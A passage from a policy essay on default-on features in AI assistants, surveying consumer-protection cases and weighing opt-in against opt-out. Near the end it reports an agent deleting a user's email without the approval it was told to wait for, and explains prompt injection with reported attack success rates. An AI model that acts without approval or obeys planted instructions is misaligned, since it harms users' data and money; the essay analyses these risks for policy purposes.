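Apple asked for the account password, but it didn't tell parents that entering it let a child buy any number of items, at up to $99.99 each, for the next 15 minutes. Parents who thought they were approving one purchase had in effect approved every purchase made in that time. In January 2014, Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and to change its billing by the end of March.

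Google had no password check for these purchases when it introduced them in 2011. It added one the next year, but didn't tell users that entering the password allowed further purchases without it for 30 minutes. Google settled in September 2014 for at least $19 million in refunds and accepted similar terms.

Amazon contested a case over in-app purchases in court. It had launched them in November 2011 without requiring a password, and later required one only for charges above $20. In April 2016, a federal judge in Seattle ruled that customers could not reasonably avoid charges that they didn't know were possible in a "free" app. The judge also counted the time people spent seeking refunds as part of their injury. Both findings would help passive users of the example assistant, who might not know that it can pay bills and would have to spend time getting their money back.

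The judge refused to order further changes because Amazon had already fixed its billing. Amazon and the FTC dropped their appeals in April 2017. The next month, Amazon began taking refund claims for more than $70 million in charges, five and a half years after it introduced the purchases.

In these cases a child pressed the "buy" button, whereas the example assistant would act without anyone pressing anything. The FTC could still use the same argument, since the account holder did not approve the charge in either case. But the Apple settlement lets Apple obtain consent to future charges in advance, rather than prompting for every purchase, provided customers can withdraw that consent at any time.

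### Fortnite's purchases and chat settings

Epic Games, the maker of the online game Fortnite, agreed in December 2022 to pay $520 million in two settlements with the FTC. In one of them, it agreed to pay $245 million in refunds over unwanted purchases. Players could buy an item by pressing a single button, and the button layout was so inconsistent that some bought items while waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview an item. Epic also saved card details by default and, until 2018, let children buy the game's currency without any action by the cardholder. When customers disputed charges with their card company, Epic locked their accounts. The settlement bars Epic from charging people without their affirmative consent and from locking accounts over disputed charges.

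The other settlement was about children's privacy. Fortnite had live voice and text chat on by default for everyone, so children could end up talking to strangers. The FTC alleged that this was unfair, and Epic now has to leave chat off for children and teenagers until a parent or the teenager turns it on. Of the American cases here, this is the clearest precedent for an order that reverses a default.

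Epic paid a $275 million penalty in the privacy case for collecting children's data in breach of a law specific to children's privacy. Under its general powers, the FTC can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, so it couldn't have fined Epic for the chat default alone.

The two settlements together equal about 6% of the more than $9 billion Epic earned from Fortnite in 2018 and 2019. By mid-2025, almost eight years after the game's release, the FTC had sent players nearly $200 million.

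### Amazon Prime

The largest settlement over an unwanted sign-up concerned Prime, Amazon's paid membership. The FTC sued in June 2023, alleging that Amazon had enrolled people without their knowledge, and Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in late September 2025 (CX Today, *Microsoft Faces Legal Action After Allegedly Misleading 2.7 Million Copilot Customers*). According to the FTC, some checkout screens had a prominent button that started a membership and a much less visible way to buy without one. Members had to get through four pages and six clicks to cancel, a process Amazon's staff called "Iliad", after the long Greek epic. Amazon shortened the process two months before the FTC sued.

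In its case against Amazon, the FTC relied partly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). Under this law, a company that treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying must disclose the terms before taking billing details, obtain express informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Just before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking billing details before disclosing the terms. Amazon settled a few days into the trial without admitting wrongdoing.

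In its settlement over Prime, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million people. It must now show a clear button for declining Prime, state the price and renewal terms, and make cancelling as easy as joining.

Amazon had to automatically refund up to $51 to people who had joined through the disputed screens and hardly used their membership. In the Fortnite case and Amazon's earlier in-app case, customers had to apply for refunds. The default matters in refund schemes too, because people who never noticed a charge are unlikely to notice an invitation to claim it back.

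Amazon's subscriptions, of which Prime is the largest, brought in about $44 billion in 2024. The settlement, which covers six years of sign-ups, equals about three weeks of that revenue.

### The click-to-cancel rule

In October 2024, the FTC adopted a rule that would have applied similar duties to almost all subscriptions and automatic renewals, online or not. It would have required sellers to get separate consent to the renewal and to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on 8 July 2025, six days before its main provisions were due to take effect.

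The court objected to the FTC's procedure. The FTC must publish a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives for any rule that will affect the economy by more than $100 million a year. The FTC had estimated a smaller effect, and when the official presiding over the hearings disagreed, it went ahead without the preliminary analysis. The court did not decide whether the FTC could adopt such a rule if it followed the required procedure.

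The FTC took the first formal step towards a new rule in early 2026, but it still has to propose a text, analyse the costs and hear objections. Until it finishes, enforcement depends on ROSCA and state laws. California, for example, has required businesses since July 2025 to get express consent to automatic renewal terms and offer an online way to cancel. TLT's *CMA launch consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions* notes that the subscription rules in Britain's 2024 consumer act won't start until spring 2027.

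None of these rules fits the example assistant well. If the maker charged for it and treated silence as acceptance, ROSCA would probably apply, and the FTC could seek penalties. But the assistant is free and the money it spends goes to other companies, so the FTC would have to rely on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, which carries no penalty for a first breach. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also stopped the FTC from using its quickest route to court to win refunds in such cases. It usually has to win an order in its own proceedings first and then show a court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

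### The FTC's subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. The agency was reportedly asking for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

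The inquiry could cover agentic features, because an agent that acted against its user's wishes might count as a safety incident. But its reported subjects do not include default-on features, unauthorized purchases or the design of update screens. A subpoena also demands evidence without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

### Microsoft's Copilot subscriptions

Microsoft added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 plans for home users in Australia on 31 October 2024 and elsewhere in January 2025. Existing subscribers paid nothing extra until their next renewal. Microsoft then moved them to a more expensive plan that included Copilot, unless they acted to prevent it.

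The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft on 27 October 2025, alleging that it had misled roughly 2.7 million Microsoft 365 subscribers. With Copilot included, the annual price rose from A$109 to A$159 for a Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for a Family plan. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365*, two emails and a blog post gave subscribers the impression that they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. They could also have switched to a "Classic" plan with the old features at the old price, but Microsoft showed it only to people who had selected "Cancel subscription" and continued to the next page. The ACCC learned of the plan from customers who had started to cancel, and it also drew on comments in forums such as Reddit.

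The ACCC's case is about what Microsoft told subscribers. The ACCC doesn't argue that adding Copilot, or renewing subscribers on the more expensive plan by default, was unlawful in itself. If the emails had mentioned the Classic plan, Microsoft could have kept the same default and avoided this complaint.

Ten days after the ACCC sued, Microsoft apologised and emailed subscribers a refund offer (Dudley-Nicholson, *Microsoft offers refunds to 3 million Australians after AI subscription confusion*). The refunds were for people who switched to the Classic plan, so anyone who also ignored this email stayed on the more expensive plan without a refund. The ACCC is still seeking penalties, compensation for customers and an injunction. The Federal Court had not ruled by 29 July 2026, according to Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes* (2026).

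Two European authorities have since opened investigations, and neither has made a finding. The Italian investigation concerns the default more directly. On 26 June 2026, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) said that Microsoft appeared to have placed consumers on a more expensive plan by default unless they withdrew from the contract. The authority is considering whether the information Microsoft gave was clear enough, and whether the way it communicated the change was an aggressive practice that restricted consumers' freedom of choice.

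Britain's CMA opened its investigation into Microsoft on 27 July 2026. It will examine whether customers received key information about the plans and their prices before renewal (CMA, *Microsoft*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026), an annual Personal plan costs £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without it. The CMA expects to gather evidence until December.

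It isn't clear whether this case could end in a fine. Subscription Insider points to the CMA's new power to impose fines without going to court, but that power covers only conduct since April 2025, three months after Microsoft began the change. The CMA's case page also refers to an older procedure, Part 8 of the Enterprise Act 2002, under which the CMA has to ask a court for an order.

All three authorities are looking at a price rise attached to an assistant. If Microsoft had added Copilot for free, the authorities would have had little to investigate under these laws, even if the assistant had started acting for people unasked. The CMA's new powers could cover such a feature if its maker misled people about it. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) explains that these powers apply whether a person or an AI agent carries out the conduct. So far the CMA has only published guidance on agents.

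### French fines over cookies and advertising

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has fined more large companies over consent screens than any other regulator in Europe. It usually relies on the French law that implements the ePrivacy Directive, which covers access to people's devices. Under the GDPR, it would often have to leave the case to the regulator in the country where the company has its European headquarters, typically Ireland. If the example assistant reads messages stored on a phone, the CNIL could act against its maker under the same French law.

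| Decision | Company | Fine | Design at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Google | €100 million | Advertising cookies placed before visitors had chosen anything |
| December 2020 | Amazon | €35 million | The same |
| December 2021 | Google | €150 million | One click to accept cookies, several to refuse |
| December 2021 | Facebook | €60 million | The same |
| December 2022 | Apple | €8 million | Personalised advertising in the App Store already switched on |
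| September 2025 | Google | €325 million | Advertisements placed among Gmail messages, and cookies set when people created accounts, both without valid consent |
| September 2025 | Shein | €150 million | Cookies placed before visitors chose, and some even after they refused |

In November 2025, the CNIL also issued smaller cookie fines of €1.5 million against American Express and €750,000 against the publisher of Vanity Fair's French website.

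Apple's fine comes closest to a penalty for a default setting. iPhones came with personalised advertising turned on, and owners had to go through several steps in the settings menu to turn it off. The CNIL treated this as a failure to obtain consent. But the fine was €8 million, about 11 minutes of Apple's revenue that year, and Apple had already changed the setting in a newer version of its software.

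The 2021 fine against Google had a more visible result. The CNIL gave Google three months to make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them, or pay a further €100,000 for each day it was late. In April 2022, Google began adding a "Reject all" button to its cookie notices across Europe. The CNIL had changed the design of a choice that hundreds of millions of people see, but Google could still find other ways to steer them. The 2025 fine was partly about how Google presented cookies on a different screen.

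### A default that X had to abandon

Ireland obtained the quickest remedy. On 7 May 2024, the social network X began using Europeans' public posts to train its AI model, Grok. In July, users noticed that a setting allowing this was already switched on. Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court for an urgent order in early August, and within days X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected from EU users since May. X made the commitment permanent in September.

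X paid no fine, and the commission opened a formal inquiry into the training only in April 2025. But the practice ended about three months after it began because the commission first asked the court to stop it and left any penalty for later. A similar order against an agentic feature that makes payments or deletes files would be valuable because it could prevent losses that a later fine wouldn't repair.

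### Meta AI in WhatsApp

Meta built its AI assistant into WhatsApp in March 2025. Italy's competition authority opened a case that July, partly concerned that users had not asked for the assistant, and said Meta might be "imposing" it on them. The legal ground, however, was abuse of a dominant position, which concerns the effect on competition and does not require user consent.

The focus of the case soon moved from users to rival AI assistants. In October 2025, Meta introduced terms that banned these assistants from the interface that businesses use to connect to WhatsApp. The Italian Competition Authority widened its investigation to cover the terms on 25 November (Italian Competition Authority, 2025), and in December it ordered Meta to suspend them. The European Commission opened its own case that month and extended it to Italy in April 2026. The Italian authority closed its investigation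 on 8 June (Armellini, 2026). According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta*, it no longer had jurisdiction to apply EU competition law to the conduct.

The next day, the Commission ordered Meta to restore, within five working days, the free access to WhatsApp that rival assistants had before October 2025. Meta had readmitted them in March for a fee, but according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the fee appeared to have the same effect as a ban. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the order can last up to three years while the investigation continues.

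Under the order, WhatsApp users can choose other assistants, but Meta may keep its own built in. The order doesn't require Meta to ask users whether they want its assistant or to provide an off switch.

Competition law can change a default when the default itself harms rivals. In 2009, Microsoft promised the European Commission that Windows would let European users choose from a screen of competing web browsers, instead of just giving them Internet Explorer. A Windows update in 2011 left the screen out, and about 15 million people didn't see it over the next 14 months. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013. Microsoft blamed a technical error, so the case is a warning to any software maker whose updates might reset a choice it has promised to respect.

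### Whether the penalties deter

Most remedies came years after the practice began, and only some of them changed the default:

| Case | Practice began | First remedy | Effect on the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, in-app purchases | 2011 | January 2014 | Charges need informed consent |
| Google, in-app purchases | 2011 | September 2014 | Charges need informed consent |
| Amazon, in-app purchases | November 2011 | May 2017 | None ordered, since Amazon had already changed it |
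| Epic, Fortnite | 2017 | December 2022 | Charges need consent, and chat is off for minors |
| Amazon Prime | 2019 or earlier | September 2025 | Clearer screens and easier cancellation |
| X, training on posts | May 2024 | August 2024 | X stopped using the posts |
| Microsoft 365, Australia | October 2024 | November 2025, offered by Microsoft | None ordered so far |
| Meta AI in WhatsApp | March 2025 | December 2025, in Italy | Rivals are back, and Meta AI is still built in |

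Authorities have acted most strongly against defaults that took money from people or exposed children to strangers. For subscriptions, they have mostly asked companies to inform users better, so users who do nothing still get whatever the company chose. This matters for agentic features because default effects can remain large even when people know about the default, as in the Afghan savings experiment.

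To judge whether a fine deters, a company's expected cost has to be compared with its gain. Ignoring legal fees and damage to its reputation, a company that cares only about profit will be deterred if the fine is at least this large:

> smallest deterrent fine = gain from the practice ÷ chance of having to pay

In the Australian case, if all 2.7 million subscribers had annual plans and renewed at the higher price, Microsoft would have received an extra A$108–135 million a year, depending on the mix of plans. The true gain is smaller, because some people wanted Copilot, some cancelled, and running Copilot costs money. The maximum penalty for each breach is A$50 million or three times the benefit, whichever is greater. If the court can't work out the benefit, 30% of turnover is used instead of three times the benefit. A fine of three times the gain deters a company only if it expects at least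 a one-in-three chance of paying it. The Federal Court could find more than one breach, so Microsoft's potential penalty is higher than the maximum for a single breach.

Refunds deter less than their headline amounts suggest. App stores typically kept 30% of each in-app purchase and passed the rest to the game's developer. A store that refunds every unauthorised charge in full, from its own funds, pays out more than three times what it earned. But if customers have to apply and fewer than 30% do, the store still makes a profit on those charges. Automatic refunds like those in the Prime settlement remove that advantage.

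Some of the strongest pressure has come before any ruling. Amazon shortened the Prime cancellation process before the FTC sued, and Microsoft offered refunds ten days after the ACCC sued. Both may have been trying to limit their losses in court, which suggests that a credible lawsuit can change a company's behaviour. But neither company gave up the practice before it was challenged.

### Fines under the Digital Fairness Act

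The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would let the European Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaches of consumer law. National authorities currently handle this enforcement. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, giving the Commission this power is the main reason for replacing a directive with a regulation, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly.

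The 6% limit would apply only to "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". Under the current rules on cooperation between authorities, that means harm in at least two thirds of member states that together have at least two thirds of the EU's population. A default that a large maker ships across Europe could easily meet that threshold, but a feature released in three countries would not. When national authorities coordinate a case, the maximum fine would still have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if they can't establish the turnover.

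Past fines have rarely come close to the legal limits. Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement was about 0.4% of its worldwide turnover in 2024, whereas 6% would have been $38 billion. The CNIL's €325 million fine was about 0.1% of the turnover of Google's parent company. The GDPR has allowed fines of up to 4% of turnover since 2018, and EU competition law allows 10%. A higher maximum will make little difference if the Commission keeps imposing a small fraction of it.

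For a smaller company, the maximum fine itself might be too low. Suppose that the maker of the example assistant made $1 a month in profit from each of its 7.5 million passive users, and that an authority took three years to act. The maker would gain $270 million. If it saw a one-in-four chance of being fined, only a fine of at least $1.08 billion would deter it. If its turnover were $5 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million. These figures are invented, but they show why an early order to switch a feature off can matter more than the maximum fine.

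The proposal would make breaches easier to prove. The European Commission's list of designs that are always unfair reportedly includes pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups. An authority could act against a pre-ticked box for a paid assistant without measuring how many people it misled. A free assistant that is on by default may not count as an "add-on", so the general ban on manipulative interfaces would have to cover it.

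Article 26, which is still only a proposal, would make it illegal for an assistant to make contracts before its user had chosen a level of autonomy, even if every purchase was a good deal and the update notice was accurate. An authority could then penalise an autonomous action simply for being on by default.

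## Which actions should require opt-in

The law already prohibits some default-on actions, such as spending a passive user's money without authority, but makers still have a good deal of freedom to decide which functions users should have to switch on. The answer can differ among the example assistant's four functions, since a poor draft wastes a few seconds of the user's time, while a wrong payment may cost a month's rent.

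### What opt-in protects

Opt-out relies on people being able to try a feature and turn it off if they dislike it. That is reasonable when the first mistake is harmless, but turning the feature off won't undo a mistake that permanently deletes a folder or sends money to a fraudster.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that the OpenClaw agent had begun deleting messages without approval after Yue connected it to a mailbox. Yue had told the agent to suggest messages to delete and wait for approval, but the mailbox was large, so the agent compressed its record of the conversation and lost that instruction. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

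Yue had opted in, so opt-in didn't prevent the mistake. But Yue knew that the agent was running and how to stop it, whereas someone who received the agent in an update might know neither.

Defenders of default-on can argue that the maker should make actions reversible instead of asking permission, but this works only for some actions. If deleted messages stay in a bin for 30 days, a mistaken deletion is a nuisance and opt-in adds little. Reversibility doesn't help once a stranger has read a confidential file, and it helps with payments only if the bank can get the money back.

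Harm to other people is a weaker reason for opt-in than it may seem, because the user can't consent on their behalf. A user who switches on automatic replies accepts the risk of embarrassing themselves, but the people who receive the messages haven't agreed to any risk. Opt-in reduces the number of such messages because fewer people use the feature, and it means that someone at least thought about the risk. To protect recipients, the maker has to limit what the assistant may send, whether the user or the maker switched it on.

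Opt-in also protects users from the maker's own interests. A default-on assistant raises the usage figures that a company shows investors and may help justify a higher subscription price, so anyone who treats the default as a recommendation is taking advice from a party that gains if they accept. Companies do lose customers by forcing unpopular features on them, and Microsoft backed down over its AI features in Teams. But this pressure depends on users noticing the problem, and they notice an unwanted button more readily than an assistant that pays every invoice two weeks early.

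A maker that needs people to opt in to a feature, such as payments, has to explain what it does. If the feature is already on, the maker gains nothing by drawing attention to its risks. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described this effect for contracts in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). They argued that the law should sometimes set a "penalty default", which the better-informed party dislikes, because that party must then reveal information to get the other side to agree to something else.

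The same incentive can lead companies to pressure users instead of explaining the choice. Since 2010, American banks have needed a customer's opt-in before charging overdraft fees on cash machine withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases. In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), the law professor Lauren Willis argued that banks undermined this default by making it very easy to opt in and by marketing overdrafts to worried customers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found in the same year that the share of new customers who opted in ranged from under 10% at some banks to more than 40% at others. Differences this large suggest that how a bank asked mattered a great deal. How well opt-in protects users therefore depends on the rules against misleading and repeated requests.

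### What opt-in costs

The inertia that keeps people in a feature they don't want also keeps them out of one they would like. Under opt-in, some users of the example assistant would keep answering routine messages by hand for years because they never opened the settings. They may include people with the most to gain, such as someone with poor eyesight who finds typing slow. Employees who had to sign up for pensions took many months to catch up with those enrolled automatically, and they lost contributions in the meantime.

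A maker can avoid much of this loss by offering a function when it would be useful. When a user opens an invoice, the program could show a button labeled "Pay this bill". The user doesn't have to search a menu or imagine in advance what the assistant might do. This approach works less well for functions that are useful only because they act unprompted, like paying a bill the user has forgotten.

Some software, such as a spam filter, is plainly worth having on by default, because the messages it wrongly catches usually go to a junk folder, where the user can recover them. The case for automatic security updates is even stronger, because they also protect other people, whom attackers can target from an infected computer. An update also has to arrive before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes, which may leave little time to ask the user first.

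Security updates can do serious damage. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Software makers that distribute changes automatically should therefore release them to a small group first. The crash isn't enough reason to require opt-in for security updates, because leaving computers unprotected also carries risks.

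These protections support turning software on by default when it prevents a loss most people want to avoid. The same argument applies weakly to the example assistant, which might save users from late fees. But nearly everyone agrees on what counts as spam, while people differ over which subscriptions to keep and when to pay a builder whose work they are unhappy with.

Supporters of default-on settings worry about consent fatigue, since an office suite may gain dozens of AI features in a year. The sensible response is to ask for consent less often, by leaving harmless functions on by default and requiring opt-in only for those that spend money or contact other people.

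Opt-in also slows adoption, which delays the discovery of faults. People who switch on a new feature early are often more skilled than average, so the maker may learn little about how it behaves for everyone else. This is a reason to recruit a varied group of testers, but it doesn't justify risking the money of 7.5 million passive users to find out how well the assistant recognises a false invoice.

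### Required choice

A maker can avoid deciding for passive users by requiring everyone to answer. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Gabriel Carroll and four colleagues studied an American company that had done this with its pension plan. Until late 1997, the company gave new employees 30 days to return a form joining or declining the plan. It then switched to telephone enrollment, and anyone who did not call stayed out.

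Three months after starting work, 69% of the employees who had to choose had joined the savings plan, compared with 41% of those who had to opt in. Employees under opt-in took about 30 months to reach the saving pattern that those required to choose had reached in three. The company also changed from paper to telephone at the same time, and the two groups joined in different years, so the comparison is less reliable than an experiment. Still, the gap of 28 percentage points suggests that many people who stayed out under opt-in had only put off the decision.

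Carroll and colleagues also worked out that requiring a choice is better than setting a default when people procrastinate and the right answer differs a lot from person to person. A default is better when nearly everyone needs the same thing, or when people know too little to choose well.

The example assistant meets both sets of conditions to some extent. Users procrastinate, and they differ in how much email they get and how much risk they can bear. But on the day of the update they know little about how often the assistant makes mistakes. This doesn't matter much for drafted replies, since users can learn by trying them, but it matters a great deal for payments, where a cautious default of "off" protects people who would otherwise have to guess.

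In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that forcing people to choose is also a form of paternalism when they would rather leave the decision to someone else. People often prefer this because they are busy, find the subject confusing or don't want the responsibility. Sunstein weighs the effort of choosing against the mistakes it prevents. Choosing is worth the effort when people know their own situation and have reason to distrust whoever would set the default, but it is a nuisance when the question is technical and the stakes are small.

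As a compromise, Sunstein suggests letting people either choose for themselves or accept a stated default. An email program could offer "Choose what the assistant may do" beside "Use the basic settings". This respects people who don't want to think about it, but only if the basic settings are safe. If they include automatic payments, the second button is equivalent to a pre-ticked consent box.

A required choice also has to come when people are willing to consider it. Someone who opens an email program to find a boarding pass will press whichever button removes the question. The maker could let people postpone their answer and keep the assistant inactive until they give one. People who never answer would then be in the same position as under opt-in.

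### A formula for passive users

The arguments can be put into a simple calculation for people who keep whichever setting they receive. It uses five quantities:

- *w* is the share of passive users who want the function.
- *b* is the yearly benefit to each person who wants it.
- *c* is the yearly nuisance to each person who doesn't.
- *e* is the chance that a user suffers a serious error in a given year.
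- *L* is the loss from such an error.

Leaving the function on is then better than leaving it off if:

> *w* × *b* > (1 − *w*) × *c* + *e* × *L*

Suppose, with invented values, that drafted replies are worth $10 a year to people who want them, cost everyone else $2 in annoyance, and never cause a serious error. The condition becomes 10*w* > 2(1 − *w*), which holds if more than one sixth of passive users want drafting. A maker can therefore justify a harmless function that is easy to ignore even if most of these users don't want it.

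If payments have the same benefit and nuisance, but 1% of users suffer a $1,500 error each year, the expected loss is $15 per user. The benefit can't exceed $10 even if everybody wants the function, so payments should require opt-in at any value of *w*.

A better assistant could pass the formula. If 80% of passive users wanted payments and the yearly chance of a serious error fell to 0.5%, the average user would gain 10 cents a year. But each year, 37,500 of the 7.5 million passive users would lose $1,500 each. The formula adds up gains and losses as if they all belonged to one person, but other users' gains don't compensate the people who lose $1,500. For large losses, passing the formula should therefore be necessary but not sufficient.

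The maker could change this by promising to refund serious errors, which would cost it about $56 million a year in the example. A maker can afford this promise if it trusts its own error rate, and refusing to make it means asking passive users to accept a risk that the maker won't accept itself.

#### Adding the cost of asking

Let *a* be the cost to each user of reading and answering a question about the function. If everyone answers correctly, a required choice spares the people who don't want the function both the nuisance and the risk. It is better than default-on if:

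> (1 − *w*) × (*c* + *e* × *L*) > *a*

Suppose that answering an opt-in question about drafting takes a minute and costs the user 50 cents. If *c* is $2 and there are no serious errors, asking is worthwhile when fewer than 75% of passive users want the function. Above 75%, the maker would interrupt everyone to spare a small minority a minor annoyance. This would be the case with spam filters, which well over 75% of passive users want.

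By the same calculation, a setup question can be the wrong way to offer payments. Suppose the average user gains too little to justify the $15 risk, but 5% of users run small businesses and would gain $60 each. After subtracting the risk, each of them is $45 better off. That averages $2.25 across all users, more than the 50-cent cost of asking. But if 10% of the others press "yes" by mistake and lose an average of $17 each, almost all of the gain disappears. If 11% do, the question does more harm than good. Under ordinary opt-in, the business owners can look for the function, and hurried users never see the question.

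#### Adding harm to others

The calculation should include harm to people other than the user. If the assistant's answers to meeting invitations cost other people an average of $5 per user each year, and the other values are the same as for drafting, the share of passive users who want the function has to exceed 58%, up from one sixth.

Requiring opt-in doesn't remove this burden on other people, because users mostly consider their own convenience when they opt in. The maker has to reduce it directly, for example by having the assistant mark a meeting as "tentative" until the user confirms it.

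The formula is useful mainly because a company must state its assumptions to use it. The company can measure *b* and *c* in trials and estimate *w* with the methods for studying passive users' preferences. The most important figure for payments is *e*, which is harder to measure because serious errors are rare and some are deliberate attacks.

### How often agents make serious mistakes

In January 2025, OpenAI published a safety report on Operator, an agent that used websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI tested a version without safeguards on 100 typical tasks and found 13 mistakes. Eight were minor or easy to reverse. The other five were more serious or hard to undo, such as emailing the wrong person and setting the wrong date for a reminder to take medicine. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards, including confirmation prompts, reduced the risk of such mistakes by about 90%.

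Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the rate is out of date. The method is still good because it separates mistakes by how easily people can undo them. A single accuracy score would count a misplaced label and a misdirected email as equal failures.

A very low error rate per task can still produce a high rate per year. Suppose the assistant pays 100 invoices a year for each user:

| Chance of a serious error per invoice | Chance of at least one in a year |
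|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.5% |

Using 1% in the formula therefore assumes that the assistant makes a serious error on only one invoice in 10,000. A maker would have to check tens of thousands of payments to confirm a rate that low, so a few weeks of employee testing is not enough.

Attackers add to these ordinary mistakes through prompt injection. They put instructions into material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Email is especially exposed because anyone who knows the user's address can send text that the assistant will read.

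Anthropic reported in its February 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without additional safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a more restricted coding test, no attack succeeded. Few real attackers are as skilled as those in such tests, and stronger models have followed. But the gap between the two settings suggests that an agent's risk depends heavily on what it can read and do, so a maker can't apply one product's attack success rate to another.

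The number of attempts matters for an email assistant because an attacker can send as many messages as the spam filter lets through. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for an earlier model with new browser safeguards, and warned that even this was a meaningful risk. If one message reached every user and fooled the example assistant 1% of the time, it would succeed against 95,000 of the 9.5 million people who have the assistant on under opt-out, compared with 20,000 people under opt-in. Criminals also have more reason to study an agent that nearly everyone has by default.

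The formula treats errors as independent across users, but an attack like this would affect many users at once. A maker could block the attack quickly after noticing it, but banks and support staff might face tens of thousands of claims in one day.

An agent is exposed to data theft if it can see private information, read content from strangers and send information out, which the programmer Simon Willison identified in 2025 as the most dangerous combination of abilities. The example assistant ships with all three. If it only drafts replies, it cannot send information out by itself, and a person sees the text before it leaves. Judging each function separately can miss this risk, because reading mail and sending mail may each look acceptable alone.

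### The off switch in Article 17

The European Commission recently weighed opt-in against opt-out for another kind of feature, designs that encourage compulsive use. Article 17 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act covers these designs, and Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily use, and certain interactions with AI among them. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and the KIDS Act, the Commission's proposal on children's safety online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

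In early 2025, the measures under consideration included disabling such features by default, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*. The Commission then held a public consultation. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes the options the Commission put forward: give people more control, for example by letting them switch off unwanted features; make the features opt-in for everyone; or make them opt-in only for minors.

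Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* reports that 72% of respondents to the consultation wanted new binding rules. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to require opt-in. Neither percentage is an estimate of what Europeans in general want, because respondents chose to take part and the second figure leaves out anyone who opposed action.

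Under the approach the European Commission chose, services would have to let adults turn off features that companies design to encourage compulsive use or can reasonably foresee will encourage it. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the impact assessment rejected turning these features off by default for everyone, partly because doing so might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, defended the choice as proportionate in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Virkkunen said that capturing attention is part of companies' business plans and that many consumers want these features.

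Under opt-in, people who want a feature can still switch it on, so its popularity alone doesn't justify leaving it on by default. The argument for leaving endless scrolling on has to depend on users who would enjoy it but would never enable it, and the Commission's public reasons don't include an estimate of how many there are.

The formula above counts only users' gains and losses, so it leaves out the effect on business models. That effect does matter to society, because revenue from users' attention funds free services. But the revenue at risk comes from people who wouldn't turn the features on. Some of them would have liked the features, and the rest are the people the law is meant to protect.

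Critics in the European Parliament focused on who has to act. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian Social Democrat, told The Brussels Times that a switch in the settings leaves all the responsibility with users, even though the apps are designed to undermine their choice. Her group wants addictive features to stay off until users explicitly consent. Liesbet Sommen, a Belgian Christian Democrat, asked why a safer default already proposed for children couldn't also apply to adults. Consumer groups had already asked for this, including in BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*. Still, BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), released just before the proposal was published, supported it overall.

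Domínguez de Olazábal also fears that, as with cookie notices, confusing controls will frustrate people until politicians weaken the rules. The comparison is awkward for supporters of opt-in, because cookie notices stem from a legal requirement for consent, and many companies responded by pestering visitors until they gave it. A rule that switched off endless scrolling by default might lead companies to pester people in the same way. The proposed ban on repeated attempts to reverse a person's decision would help, if authorities enforced it.

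The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that companies including Apple, Google and TikTok objected to any new rules, telling the Commission that existing law already covered these harms. TikTok also argued, according to *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*, that research on "digital addiction" is still developing and that screen time is a poor measure of harm. It wants companies to assess and reduce their own risks instead of facing universal bans. Uncertainty about harm weakens the case for a strict default, but it also gives companies, which hold most of the data, little reason to resolve that uncertainty.

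The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Getting Digital Fairness Right* (2026) calls for explicit bans on misleading interfaces but opposes "design mandates". It also criticises manipulative defaults that limit people's choices. A legal requirement that a feature start switched off would presumably count as a design mandate.

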